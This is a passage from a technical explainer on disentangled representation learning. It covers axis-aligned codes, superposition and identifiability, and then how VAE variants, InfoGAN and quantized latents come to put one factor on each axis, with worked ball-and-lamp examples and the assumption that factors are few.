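# Disentangled Representations and the Assumption of Few Latent Factors

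## What are factors of variation, and what does it mean to give each its own axis?

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a trained network produces from an input such as a photograph or a sentence. A disentangled representation separates the underlying quantities that determined the input, which researchers call factors of variation, or factors. In a photograph of a face, the factors might include the direction of the light, the angle of the head and the colour of the hair, and almost every pixel depends on several of them at once.

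A person can inspect a representation sorted by factor, and a later system that needs only the angle of the head can use that number and ignore the rest. The second benefit is less clear in practice. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 models and could not confirm that disentanglement lets later systems learn from fewer examples.

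### From factors to data and back

Work on disentanglement usually models data as generated in two steps. The first step randomly draws the values of the n factors, **z** = (z₁, …, zₙ). The second turns those values into the observation **x**. If the second step is deterministic, then **x** = g(**z**), where the unknown function g is called the generator.

Representation learning trains an encoder, a function that maps each observation to m numbers. Each number is one latent dimension, and m is the width of the representation. In the unsupervised setting, the encoder is trained on the observations alone, without **z**, g or even n, and this causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

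For example, a ball might appear anywhere on a dark picture of 64 by 64 grey pixels. Its horizontal position x and vertical position y each run from 0 to 1 and vary independently. The whole picture, written in bold as **x**, consists of 4,096 numbers but has only two factors of variation, x and y. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on nearly the same data, a soft-edged blob at varying places on a black canvas.

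*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), the review that gave the field its goal, argues that an encoder should disentangle as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. The review contrasts this with the older goal of invariance, in which a feature stops responding to some kind of change in the input. Invariance is fine when that change will never matter, but usually nobody can tell in advance, and one representation may have to serve several tasks that need different factors.

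Bengio and colleagues set no limit on the number of factors when they stated this aim, but they expected only a small fraction of the possible factors to be relevant to any one observation. They also did not require one number per factor, and thought that some factors, such as an object's position in space, should be represented by a group of numbers.

Later work made the stricter requirement explicit. Burgess and colleagues, citing the review, define a disentangled representation as one in which single latent units are sensitive to single factors and fairly insensitive to the others. Locatello and colleagues describe much the same intuition but add that no formal definition was widely accepted at the time. Some formal definitions don't use axes at all. A code that meets the stricter requirement is axis-aligned, meaning that each factor has its own coordinate.

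### One ball, three codes

Suppose the encoder maps each picture of the ball to two numbers. The obvious code is (x, y). This code is axis-aligned because moving the ball sideways changes only the first number, and moving it up changes only the second.

Another encoder might return (x + y, x − y). Any sideways movement then changes both numbers, as does any upward movement, so either number alone is a confusing mixture of x and y. No information is lost, though, because x is half the sum of the two numbers and y is half their difference.

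We can describe such codes by their feature directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature adds its own fixed vector to the total, scaled by the feature's value. ("Feature" is the usual word for a factor in research on trained networks.) In the code (x, y), the feature directions are (1, 0) for x and (0, 1) for y. In the code (x + y, x − y), they are (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are also orthogonal, or at right angles, because the products of their matching coordinates sum to zero: 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. Apart from a change of scale and a mirror flip, the second code is the first one turned by 45 degrees. In a rotated code like this, every factor keeps an independent direction, but not one along a coordinate axis.

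Now add a lamp to the scene. It is off in 99 pictures out of 100, and its state s is 0 when off and 1 when on. The encoder still returns only two numbers, which are now (x + 2s, y + 2s). The lamp's feature direction is the diagonal (2, 2), which is not orthogonal to either of the other two. The three directions can't all be orthogonal, because a plane has at most two mutually orthogonal directions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

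The rotated code and the lamp code both fail to be axis-aligned, for largely unrelated reasons. The rotated code has enough dimensions but uses the wrong axes, so turning the axes by 45 degrees fixes it completely. The lamp code lacks a third dimension, and no rotation can fix that. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation leaves the inner products between feature directions unchanged, so directions that overlap before a rotation overlap by the same amount after it.

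The lamp code also shows that whether factors line up with the axes is a separate question from whether they overlap. The directions for the ball's x and y lie exactly along the axes, but both coordinates also change with the lamp. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would put the lamp's direction along an axis but take the ball's two directions off the axes.

Superposition and a plain rotation can look alike at first in a trained network because both produce polysemantic neurons, which are single units that respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron can take part in representing every input even when there are no more features than dimensions. Finding polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

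### Reading a factor back

A linear readout recovers a factor as a weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant if needed. For example, half the sum of the two numbers in the rotated code is a linear readout of x. Linear readouts get special attention because a typical network layer begins by taking weighted sums. Elhage and colleagues observe that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step.

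Orthogonal directions make linear readout simple, because projecting onto one direction picks up nothing from the others. But the directions only need to be independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For example, the code (x + y, y) has feature directions (1, 0) for x and (1, 1) for y. These are not orthogonal, but y is still the second number and x is the first minus the second. The lamp code has three directions in a plane, which can never be independent, so no set of linear readouts recovers x, y and s exactly from it.

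| Code | Feature directions | Axis-aligned? | All orthogonal? | Exact linear readout of every factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| (x + y, x − y) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | no | yes | yes |
| (x + 2s, y + 2s) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 2) | no | no | no |

A non-linear rule can do better, recovering all three factors exactly. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1 when the lamp is off and between 2 and 3 when it is on. So if the numbers exceed 1, the rule records the lamp as on and subtracts 2 from each.

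This no longer works if we replace the lamp with a dimmable one, whose brightness b can be anything from 0 to 1, and write the scene as (x + b, y + b). The numbers (0.7, 0.9) could then mean a ball at (0.7, 0.9) with the lamp off or a ball at (0.2, 0.4) with the lamp at half brightness, and no decoder can tell which.

Authors differ on whether the dimmable case counts as superposition. Elhage and colleagues use the term when there are more features than dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, require that each feature's direction overlap with another's and that some decoder recover every feature to within a set tolerance. The dimmable lamp fails their definition because its value can't be recovered. Their overlap condition can also hold for a code such as (x + y, y), which has as many dimensions as factors. Comparing the number of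 features with the number of dimensions is therefore the more direct test of whether factors outnumber dimensions, and whether they can be recovered is a separate question.

Recovery depends heavily on sparsity. A factor is sparse if it is zero in most examples, like the lamp but unlike the ball's position. A set of n factors is k-sparse if at most k of them are non-zero in any one example. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two on-or-off features stored in a single number as their difference, f₁ − f₂. Each is on with probability p, independently of the other. A positive value means the first is on, and a negative value means the second is on. The decoder is wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability p². The features then cancel to zero, and the decoder outputs off for both.

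At p = 0.01, this decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature, and the share approaches 100% as p shrinks. The best linear readout stays at 50% however rare the features become. Sparsity makes collisions rare, but only a non-linear decoder benefits from that here.

### When the axes mean something

A network may work equally well with the rotated code or with (x, y). If the next layer starts with weighted sums, its weights can absorb the rotation, so it computes exactly what it would have computed from (x, y). Elhage and colleagues use word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model, to make the general point that the original coordinates aren't special. If we apply any invertible linear map to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow, the coordinates change but the model behaves identically.

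Coordinates form a privileged basis when the architecture or the training loss makes them special. This usually happens because a layer applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, so rotating the coordinates first would change the result. By this definition, the neurons of a convolutional network have a privileged basis, but word embeddings do not. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with the axes but does not guarantee it. It also does not add dimensions, so three factors in two dimensions remain superposed whether or not the basis is privileged.

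Elhage and colleagues describe disentanglement research as an attempt to impose a strong privileged basis on representations that have none by default. This addresses the problem of features being rotated relative to the axes, but it is unclear whether it also addresses superposition.

To describe in theory how closely an encoder has matched the true factors, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, study the function that maps the true factors to the learned coordinates, which is the generator followed by the encoder. An encoder that returned (−3y, 2x) would swap the ball's two factors and change their scale and sign, but each factor would still have its own coordinate, so the encoder identifies the factors up to permutation (and scale). An encoder that returned (x + y, x − y) would identify them only up to a linear map, because each coordinate mixes both factors,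 though the mixing can be inverted.

A linear readout can establish only the weaker grade. A readout trained on either encoder would recover x and y perfectly, so its accuracy would not show whether each factor had its own axis. Calling a representation axis-aligned means claiming the stronger grade.

Both grades are usually defined for equal m and n. Joshi and colleagues extend them to unequal numbers by matching each set of recovered factors with a set of the same number of coordinates. Under that rule, two coordinates can identify at most two factors, so the lamp code could not count as identifying all three, even though a simple threshold recovers each one.

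### Three widths and two awkward words

Whether the factors are "few" depends on what we compare them with. One comparison is the size of the raw data, which is 4,096 pixels in the ball example. Another is the width of the bottleneck, a narrow layer from which a second network must rebuild the input. Many methods for learning disentangled representations use one, and Locatello and colleagues fixed theirs at 10 dimensions. A third is the width of a hidden layer in a network trained for some other purpose, which is what research on superposition mostly studies. Joshi and colleagues mention a Llama language model whose representations are, coincidentally, also 4,096 numbers wide.

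The number of factors can be small compared with the number of pixels but large compared with the width of the layer that stores them. Locatello and colleagues describe the usual premise as a latent variable of substantially lower dimension than the data. A scene with 300 factors would satisfy that premise for a picture of 4,096 pixels, but it would still have 30 times as many factors as a bottleneck of 10 has dimensions. Superposition depends on how the number of factors compares with the layer's width, which the number of pixels does not determine.

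Papers use the word "overcomplete" in opposite senses. Joshi and colleagues use it for a code with more dimensions than factors, and their "overcompleteness ratio" is dimensions divided by factors. Shi and colleagues use the same name for factors divided by dimensions. Ten factors in five dimensions therefore have a ratio of one half under the first definition and two under the second. Prieto and colleagues use the word in the second sense when they describe features in superposition as an over-complete basis, meaning one with more directions than the space has dimensions. It is safer to say "more factors than dimensions" or "more dimensions than factors".

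"Disentangle" also has a newer meaning. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses it for separating superposed features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sparse combination of a larger set of learned directions. Disentangling the ball's position in the older sense changes (x + y, x − y) to (x, y) without adding any coordinates, while disentangling the lamp code in the newer sense turns two numbers into three.

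## How do autoencoders and GANs come to put one factor on each axis?

Disentangling in the older sense needs a training method that tends to produce (x, y) rather than (x + y, x − y). Between 2013 and 2018, researchers developed several such methods, mostly variations on the variational autoencoder, or VAE. The VAE's tendency to settle on particular axes turned out to come largely from a simplification its inventors made for convenience.

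### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the observation from the code. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt version, but this doesn't determine which axes the code uses, because the decoder's weights can compensate for any rotation of the code.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, made the code random. Call the learned code **h**, to keep it apart from the true factors **z** (papers often use z for both), and call each latent dimension a latent for short. For each observation, the VAE does the following:

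1. The encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every latent.
2. The VAE draws a random number εⱼ from a standard normal distribution and sets hⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ.
3. The decoder turns **h** into a probability distribution over observations. The higher the probability of the original observation, the better the reconstruction.

The encoder defines a Gaussian distribution over codes, written q(**h**|**x**). Its covariance matrix is diagonal, so for a given picture the noise in each latent is independent of the noise in the others. Kingma and Welling note in a footnote that they chose this for simplicity and that the method doesn't require it.

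The model also needs a prior, p(**h**), which describes how the codes are distributed before any observation. The usual prior gives every latent an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This unit Gaussian looks the same from every direction.

Training then maximises a reconstruction term minus a KL term:

E[log p(**x**|**h**)] − KL(q(**h**|**x**) ‖ p(**h**))

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. For these Gaussians it has a simple formula:

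KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing, but it also tells the decoder nothing about the picture. A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 costs about 2.3 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

The whole objective is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the observation. The gap between the two is also a KL divergence, from the encoder's distribution to the ideal posterior, which is the distribution over codes that the prior and the decoder jointly imply for that observation. An encoder that can't match the ideal posterior therefore lowers the ELBO, and the choice of axes affects the ELBO through this mismatch.

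### β-VAE and its noisy channels

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term by a constant β:

E[log p(**x**|**h**)] − β · KL(q(**h**|**x**) ‖ p(**h**))

"beta-VAE: Learning Basic Visual Concepts with a Constrained Variational Framework" derives its objective by seeking the best reconstruction subject to a cap on the KL term, with β as the multiplier that enforces the cap. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and larger values were expected to produce disentangled codes. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a β-VAE with β = 250 encoded head angle, emotion and hairstyle in separate latents. The ordinary VAE mixed head angle with emotion, glasses and gender.

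The best β varies between datasets. Higgins and colleagues used 5 for pictures of chairs and 20 for computer-generated faces. They could not calculate the best value in advance, so they suggested choosing it with some labelled data or by looking at the pictures.

They expected disentanglement because the prior has independent coordinates and a larger β pulls the code towards the prior. But they pointed out that independent latents need not match the factors. A year later, Burgess and colleagues, an overlapping team, wrote that the cause of the alignment was still unknown, and proposed an explanation that treats each latent as a noisy communication channel. The encoder sends μⱼ, and the decoder receives μⱼ plus noise of size σⱼ. The KL term is then an upper limit on the information the channels carry per picture.

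The encoder can reduce the KL term by moving the means closer together or by adding noise. Either way, the codes for different pictures overlap more and the decoder confuses them more often. Confusing two pictures that look alike adds little reconstruction error, so the loss is lowest when similar pictures have nearby codes.

Burgess and colleagues saw this in their blob pictures, where the ordinary VAE spread the two position factors over four latents. In much of the code, a small change moved the blob slightly, but at some boundaries it made the blob jump or made the decoder draw two blobs. A β-VAE with β = 150 used only two latents, and a small step along either moved the blob slightly.

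A code with two latents for two factors could still be rotated, so that each latent mixes both factors. Burgess and colleagues accept that keeping similar pictures together would not by itself prevent this. They offered a second hypothesis to explain the alignment, that β-VAE separates factors because they contribute differently to the reconstruction.

They measured those contributions on dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on a black background that vary in position, size, rotation and type of shape. For this they built a simplified model that received the true factors, each with its own learned scale and learned noise. They held its total KL close to a target capacity, which they raised from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. The factors entered one after another:

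| Capacity | What the reconstructions captured |
|---|---|
| 3.1 nats | position |
| 7.3 nats | position and size |
| 15.4 nats | position, size and type of shape |
| 23.8 nats | position, size, type of shape and rotation |

Position probably comes first because the training compares images pixel by pixel, so a shape a few pixels out of place scores very poorly. Below 5 nats, the horizontal and vertical positions shared all the capacity equally. This experiment measures how much each factor matters to the reconstruction, but it doesn't test whether an encoder can find the factors, because every channel had a true factor from the start.

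Burgess and colleagues then applied the same rising target to a real encoder, in a method now usually called AnnealedVAE:

E[log p(**x**|**h**)] − γ · |KL(q(**h**|**x**) ‖ p(**h**)) − C|

The constant γ is large (1,000 in these experiments), so the KL term stays near the target C. For dSprites, C rose from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. On a coloured version of the dataset, separate latents coded for vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three more coded for colour, and the other two of the ten stayed unused. The reconstructions were also sharper than those of a β-VAE with a fixed β. The result on pictures of chairs is harder to judge because nobody knows exactly which factors the axes should match.

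### Why the axes stop being arbitrary

Burgess and colleagues suspected that the diagonal covariance caused the alignment. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) worked out the mathematics and tested it in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

Suppose we rotate a trained VAE's code and have the decoder undo the rotation. The reconstruction doesn't change. The prior is the same in every direction, so the KL term doesn't change either, as long as the encoder can rotate its noise along with the code. An encoder that could output any Gaussian, including one tilted relative to the axes, would therefore get the same score for every rotation. The usual encoder can't output tilted Gaussians, and this restriction makes some axes score better than others.

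A linear example with two latents shows the size of the effect. Suppose the decoder shifts the picture by 2 for every unit of h₁ and by 1 for every unit of h₂, in perpendicular directions, and the pixels carry random noise with variance 1. The ideal posterior then has a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1 + 2² = 5 for h₁ and 1 + 1² = 2 for h₂, where the first 1 in each sum comes from the prior. The precision matrix is diag(5, 2), with zeros off the diagonal, so an encoder with diagonal covariance can match the posterior exactly.

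Now rotate the code by 45 degrees. The ideal precision matrix has 3.5 in both diagonal places and entries of size 1.5 in the other two, so the uncertainty in one latent is linked to the uncertainty in the other. The encoder has no way to express the link. Its best option is a precision of 3.5 for each latent, and the remaining divergence is half the gap between the log of the product of the diagonal entries and the log of the determinant:

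½ (ln 12.25 − ln 10) ≈ 0.10 nats

The model gives the data the same log-probability under both codes, so the rotated code scores 0.10 nats lower per picture. This penalty shrinks steadily as the code turns back towards its original axes. It grows if the two latents differ more in importance. With precisions of 50 and 2, for example, the same rotation lowers the score by about 0.96 nats. But if both precisions are 5, the rotated matrix is still diag(5, 5), so the penalty is zero at every angle and no choice of axes is favoured.

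Rolínek and colleagues prove a similar result for non-linear decoders by treating the decoder as linear near each code. They look for the rotation and noise levels that add the least reconstruction error for a fixed KL loss. At every optimum, each latent changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the others.

The proof assumes that each latent either has little noise or is pure noise that the decoder ignores. This seems reasonable in practice, since the approximation to the KL term based on it stayed within 3% of the true value for at least 90% of training in all the experiments. The proof also treats the error caused by noise separately from the rest of the objective. It therefore shows a pressure towards perpendicular directions but doesn't guarantee that full training will reach them.

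In their linear example, the decoder maps (x, y) to (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). Noise in x causes 50/3 times as much squared error as the same noise in y, because the squared coefficients sum to 50 for x and 3 for y. If the encoder divides a fixed amount of noise between x and y to minimize the total error, that error is 24.5 in suitable units. Rotating the code by 45 degrees raises the minimum to 52.4.

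In the same example, the directions for x and y, (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), are not quite perpendicular, and turning the code by about 5 degrees reduces the damage further, to 23.2. So if x and y were the true factors, the VAE's best axes would differ slightly from them. Locally, the VAE behaves like principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of the variance they account for. These directions match the factors only if the factors change the picture in perpendicular directions and by different amounts.

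To test the role of the diagonal covariance, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output tilted Gaussians. They scored each model from 0 to 1, with higher scores when one latent predicts a factor much better than any other latent. They made the linear data by stretching a square along one side and placing it in three dimensions.

| Model | Score on dSprites | Score on linear data |
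|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 0.71 |

Without the diagonal restriction, β-VAE did little better than an autoencoder with no KL term. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although even with the restriction the dSprites score was only 0.33 and varied considerably between runs.

In practice, too, when the two factors of the linear data had the same scale, the β-VAE learned a different rotation each time it restarted, and the average score was 0.51. Multiplying one factor by 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and multiplying it by 1.5 raised the score to 0.98.

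The ball's x and y are close to this equal case, because an error in x is about as bad as an error in y. Unequal importance therefore does little to push a β-VAE toward horizontal and vertical axes rather than diagonal ones on the blob pictures, even when it uses the right number of latents.

The value of β still has to be reasonable. In these experiments, the KL term was negligible when β was too small, and too large a β left fewer active latents than factors. The diagonal covariance can't correct a shortage of latents, because it affects only how a code is rotated.

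### Penalising dependence between latents

PCA finds directions of high variance, which need not be independent of one another. Several later methods explicitly encourage independence.

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, started from the poor reconstructions of β-VAE. Averaged over the dataset, the KL term splits into two parts:

average KL = I(**x**; **h**) + KL(q(**h**) ‖ p(**h**))

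The first part is the mutual information between picture and code, or how much the code reveals about the picture. The second compares the prior with q(**h**), the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. A large β penalises both parts, although the decoder needs the information in the first. Their method, FactorVAE, leaves the KL term at its ordinary weight and adds a separate penalty:

ELBO − γ · KL(q(**h**) ‖ Πⱼ q(hⱼ))

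This penalty, the total correlation, measures how far the joint distribution of the latents is from the one they would have if each kept its marginal distribution but varied independently of the others. It is zero when the latents are independent.

Calculating the total correlation exactly would take too long, so FactorVAE estimates it with a second network. FactorVAE shuffles the values of each latent separately across a batch of codes, which destroys any dependence between latents. The second network learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and its confidence gives the estimate. Kim and Mnih warn that a low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement, because a code of pure noise has a total correlation of zero but contains no information about the image.

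Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, arrived independently at the same objective by splitting the KL term three ways:

average KL = I(**x**; **h**) + KL(q(**h**) ‖ Πⱼ q(hⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(hⱼ) ‖ p(hⱼ))

The middle term is the total correlation, and the last measures how far each individual latent departs from its prior. Their method, β-TCVAE, multiplies only the total correlation by β and leaves the other two terms at weight 1. Removing the mutual-information penalty made no significant difference in Chen and colleagues' tests. The β-TCVAE objective is the same as FactorVAE's with γ = β − 1, but β-TCVAE estimates the total correlation from each training batch, without a second network. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer account of Locatello and colleagues' large comparison, describes this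 estimate as tractable but biased.

Chen and colleagues also claim that β-VAE works because of the total correlation inside the KL term. The ball example shows that this can't be right, at least for rotations. If x and y are uniform and independent, and we ignore the encoder's noise, the code (x, y) has a total correlation of zero. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives latents proportional to x + y and x − y, which are dependent because x − y must be close to 0 when x + y is close to its maximum of 2. The total correlation is now 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats.

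But the last term of the split falls by exactly the same 0.31 nats, because each latent on its own now has a triangular distribution, which is closer to the Gaussian prior than a uniform one is. The two terms add up to the divergence between the whole code and a round Gaussian, and no rotation changes that sum. β-VAE multiplies both terms by the same β, so the two changes cancel for any value of β.

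FactorVAE and β-TCVAE put extra weight on the total correlation alone, which penalises a rotated code but not (x, y). They can therefore align the latents with the ball's own axes even though x and y matter equally, which the diagonal covariance can't do. This depends on the shape of the distributions. If x and y were Gaussian with equal variance, the rotated latents would also be independent, and the penalty would be zero for both codes.

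The results of Rolínek and colleagues fit this account. Their β-VAE with full covariance had the same three terms in its objective, including total correlation, but scored only 0.12 on dSprites. Chen and colleagues found that lower total correlation goes with better disentanglement, but their models were trained with β-TCVAE, which gives total correlation its own weight.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, used a cheaper penalty. Their method, DIP-VAE, only asks that the latents be uncorrelated and have variance 1. If V is the covariance matrix of the latents over the dataset, the objective is:

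ELBO − λ₁ Σ (Vᵢⱼ)² − λ₂ Σ (Vᵢᵢ − 1)²

The first sum runs over all pairs of different latents and the second over single latents. The method has two versions, DIP-VAE-I, which calculates V from the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II, which calculates it from the sampled codes, including their noise. DIP-VAE-I forces every latent's mean to vary, even if there is nothing left to encode, so it may split one factor across several latents. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend DIP-VAE-II when there are fewer factors than latents.

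Covariance is a weaker test than total correlation. The ball's x + y and x − y are uncorrelated whenever x and y have equal variance, so once the latents are scaled to variance 1, the penalty is zero for both the rotated code and (x, y). Kumar and colleagues suggest adding third-order moments (averages of products of three latents), but these would not distinguish the two codes either, because the ball's positions fill a symmetrical square. Any preference for one code over the other would have to come from the VAE part of the objective.

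### Codes with a shape chosen in advance

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator and a discriminator but no encoder. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, the discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real ones, and the generator learns from the discriminator's output. An ordinary GAN does not restrict how the generator uses its random inputs, so a single input need not correspond to anything recognisable.

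Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, divided the inputs into a large block of noise and a small code **c**. The generator could simply ignore the code, so they added a reward for mutual information between the code and the picture. Calculating this exactly requires the true distribution of codes given a picture, which is unavailable. InfoGAN instead trains a network Q to guess the code from the generated picture, which gives a lower bound:

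E[log Q(**c**|**x**)] + H(**c**) ≤ I(**c**; **x**)

Here H(**c**) is the entropy of the code, or how uncertain the code is before anyone sees the picture, and it stays fixed during training. Training adjusts the generator and Q together to raise the bound, which enters the GAN's objective with a weight λ. Q shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation.

For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the code had one ten-way choice and two continuous numbers, alongside 62 noise variables. The ten-way choice came to select the digit. Matching each of its values to a digit gave a classifier with 5% error, although training used no labels. One continuous number controlled the slant of the digit and the other its width.

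A person who knows that there are ten digits has already supplied part of this answer. Higgins and colleagues similarly objected that InfoGAN's performance is sensitive to the distribution and number of the codes. The evidence on computer-generated faces is also selective, because Chen, Duan and colleagues show the best of five runs for each factor and used different training settings for different factors. Their results show that the codes can line up with factors, but not how often.

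Rotating the continuous codes before generating a picture preserves mutual information, so mutual information can't explain why the codes align with single factors. A likelier source is Q, the network that predicts codes from generated pictures, because it makes an independent Gaussian prediction for each continuous code. If a rotation makes the uncertainty in one code depend on another, Q can't represent that dependence and the bound drops. The VAE's diagonal covariance imposes essentially the same constraint.

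*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) proposes a code with built-in axes. The encoder outputs a continuous number for each latent, and the method rounds it to the nearest value in a short learned list specific to that latent. The possible codes form a regular grid, and the decoder receives only points on that grid. Rounding blocks the gradients needed for training, so the method uses the straight-through estimator, a standard trick that passes gradients back as if no rounding had happened. The paper applies the idea to both an autoencoder and a version of InfoGAN.

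When each latent can take only a fixed list of values, the possible codes form a grid, and a rotated code may no longer fit it. Suppose the ball can occupy only five horizontal and five vertical positions, and each latent has a list of five values. The code (x, y) fits exactly. In the rotated code, x + y and x − y each take nine values, too many for a list of five.

The grid excludes this rotation but not every code that mixes the factors. The 25 pictures could occupy the 25 grid points in any order, and in most orders a small movement of the ball would change both latents. An encoder and decoder would have to learn a far more irregular function to use such a code, so the method probably depends on networks learning smooth functions more easily than irregular ones.

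### What newer VAE methods change

Several VAE methods from 2024 onwards recombine these parts. For example, *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) applies a total correlation penalty to discrete codes, where each latent is one of K codebook entries instead of a continuous number.

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, merge three of the older objectives into one loss, which training minimises:

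reconstruction error + β · |KL(q(**h**|**x**) ‖ p(**h**)) − C| + γ · total correlation

The method is called bfVAE. Setting C and γ to zero gives β-VAE, and setting β to 1 and C to zero gives FactorVAE. Setting γ to zero and raising C during training gives the AnnealedVAE loss.

Lang and colleagues want the extra flexibility mainly for tabular data, such as the columns of a spreadsheet. Neighbouring pixels in an image repeat much of the same information, so a tight bottleneck may lose little. Table columns usually overlap less, so the same bottleneck could discard something important. They therefore suggest a larger C for tables. On seven tabular and image datasets, they found that bfVAE balanced disentanglement and reconstruction better overall than five other VAE models. Some of those models are special cases of bfVAE, so a well-tuned bfVAE ought to do at least as well as those.

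Swapping two latents leaves all the VAE objectives above unchanged, so factors are learned only up to permutation, and size might be the third latent in one training run and the seventh in the next. To deal with this, Lang and colleagues train each model several times and match the latents across runs before interpreting them, which also guards against reading too much into a single lucky run.

Two papers revise the total correlation penalty. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) repeatedly splits it into smaller terms, some of which involve the joint distributions of several latents. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) relaxes the requirement that all the latents be independent of one another. This requirement is strong for real data, where factors such as age and hair colour tend to vary together.

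## Where do these methods assume that the factors are few?

Researchers who call the factors few may also mean that their number is small in itself, not just smaller than the number of pixels or latents. A scene with 300 factors and 400 latents would have fewer factors than latents, but hardly anyone would call 300 a small number. Locatello and colleagues seem to mean a small number when they attribute real-world data to "a few" factors in their abstract.

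### Fewer factors than pixels

The assumption comes from a condition on the generator, g. Theorems about recovering factors usually require g to be one-to-one, so that no two settings of the factors produce the same picture. If g is also continuous and the factors vary continuously, there can't be more factors than pixels. This limit is very loose, since it allows a picture of 4,096 pixels to have up to 4,096 factors.

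In practice the methods rely on a stronger assumption, that the factors are far fewer than the pixels. A model with a bottleneck of ten numbers can rebuild a picture only if about ten numbers are enough to describe it. Clean computer graphics meet this condition because they are generated from a small set of factors.

Noisy pictures violate the assumption that the factors are few, at least if we take it literally. Locatello and colleagues made the Noisy-dSprites dataset by filling the background of each dSprites picture with random noise. Every background pixel is then a separate random quantity, so thousands of numbers determine the picture. They treat the noise as randomness in the second step of data generation, not as extra factors, and their models' reconstructions left it out. So the methods require that few quantities be worth reconstructing.

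### No more factors than latents

Higgins and colleagues state this requirement explicitly in the β-VAE problem statement. They ask for a latent vector with M ≥ K coordinates, where K is the number of conditionally independent factors. Factors are conditionally independent if, for a given picture, learning one reveals nothing more about the others. Any remaining factors may stay mixed together in a separate group of latents. The inequality therefore covers only the factors that Higgins and colleagues hoped to separate, but the latent vector also needs room for the rest because all the latents together must generate the whole picture.

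*Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) points out that another definition, under which each latent captures at most one factor, implicitly assumes the same inequality. There must be at least as many latents as factors, or the latents could not explain every factor. According to Joshi and colleagues, theory usually assumes that m equals n, but in practice m is usually larger, often much larger.

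Because the goal is to give each factor its own coordinate, a representation of n factors needs at least n coordinates, whatever the training method.

Counting the factors is less simple when some of them determine others. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. A code containing only temperature and current would therefore lose no information, even though it has two dimensions and there are four factors.

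Some factors need more than one latent. When Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE on dSprites, rotation took up two latents, which seemed to encode the sine and cosine of the angle. Angles wrap around, so a single continuous latent can't give 359 degrees and 1 degree similar codes while keeping all the other angles distinct.

### What the prior and the KL penalty require

The training objectives contain no such inequality. A factorised prior, which treats the latents as independent, can have any number of latents and has no term for the factors. Suppose a model has two latents for four independent factors, z₁ to z₄. The code (z₁ + z₂, z₃ + z₄) has independent latents, so its total correlation is zero, yet each latent mixes two factors. Independence therefore doesn't show that there are enough latents to represent each factor separately.

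The KL penalty does limit how many latents a model uses, but it does so by charging for each one. A linear example shows how. Suppose the decoder assumes noise of variance 1 in every pixel, and the pictures follow a Gaussian distribution with variance s along some direction, noise included. If a latent reduces the remaining error along that direction from s to D, the loss from that direction is at least

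D/2 + (β/2) ln(s/D)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the KL penalty. The sum is smallest when D = β. If s is less than β, using the latent increases the KL penalty by more than it reduces the reconstruction error, so the best solution does not use it.

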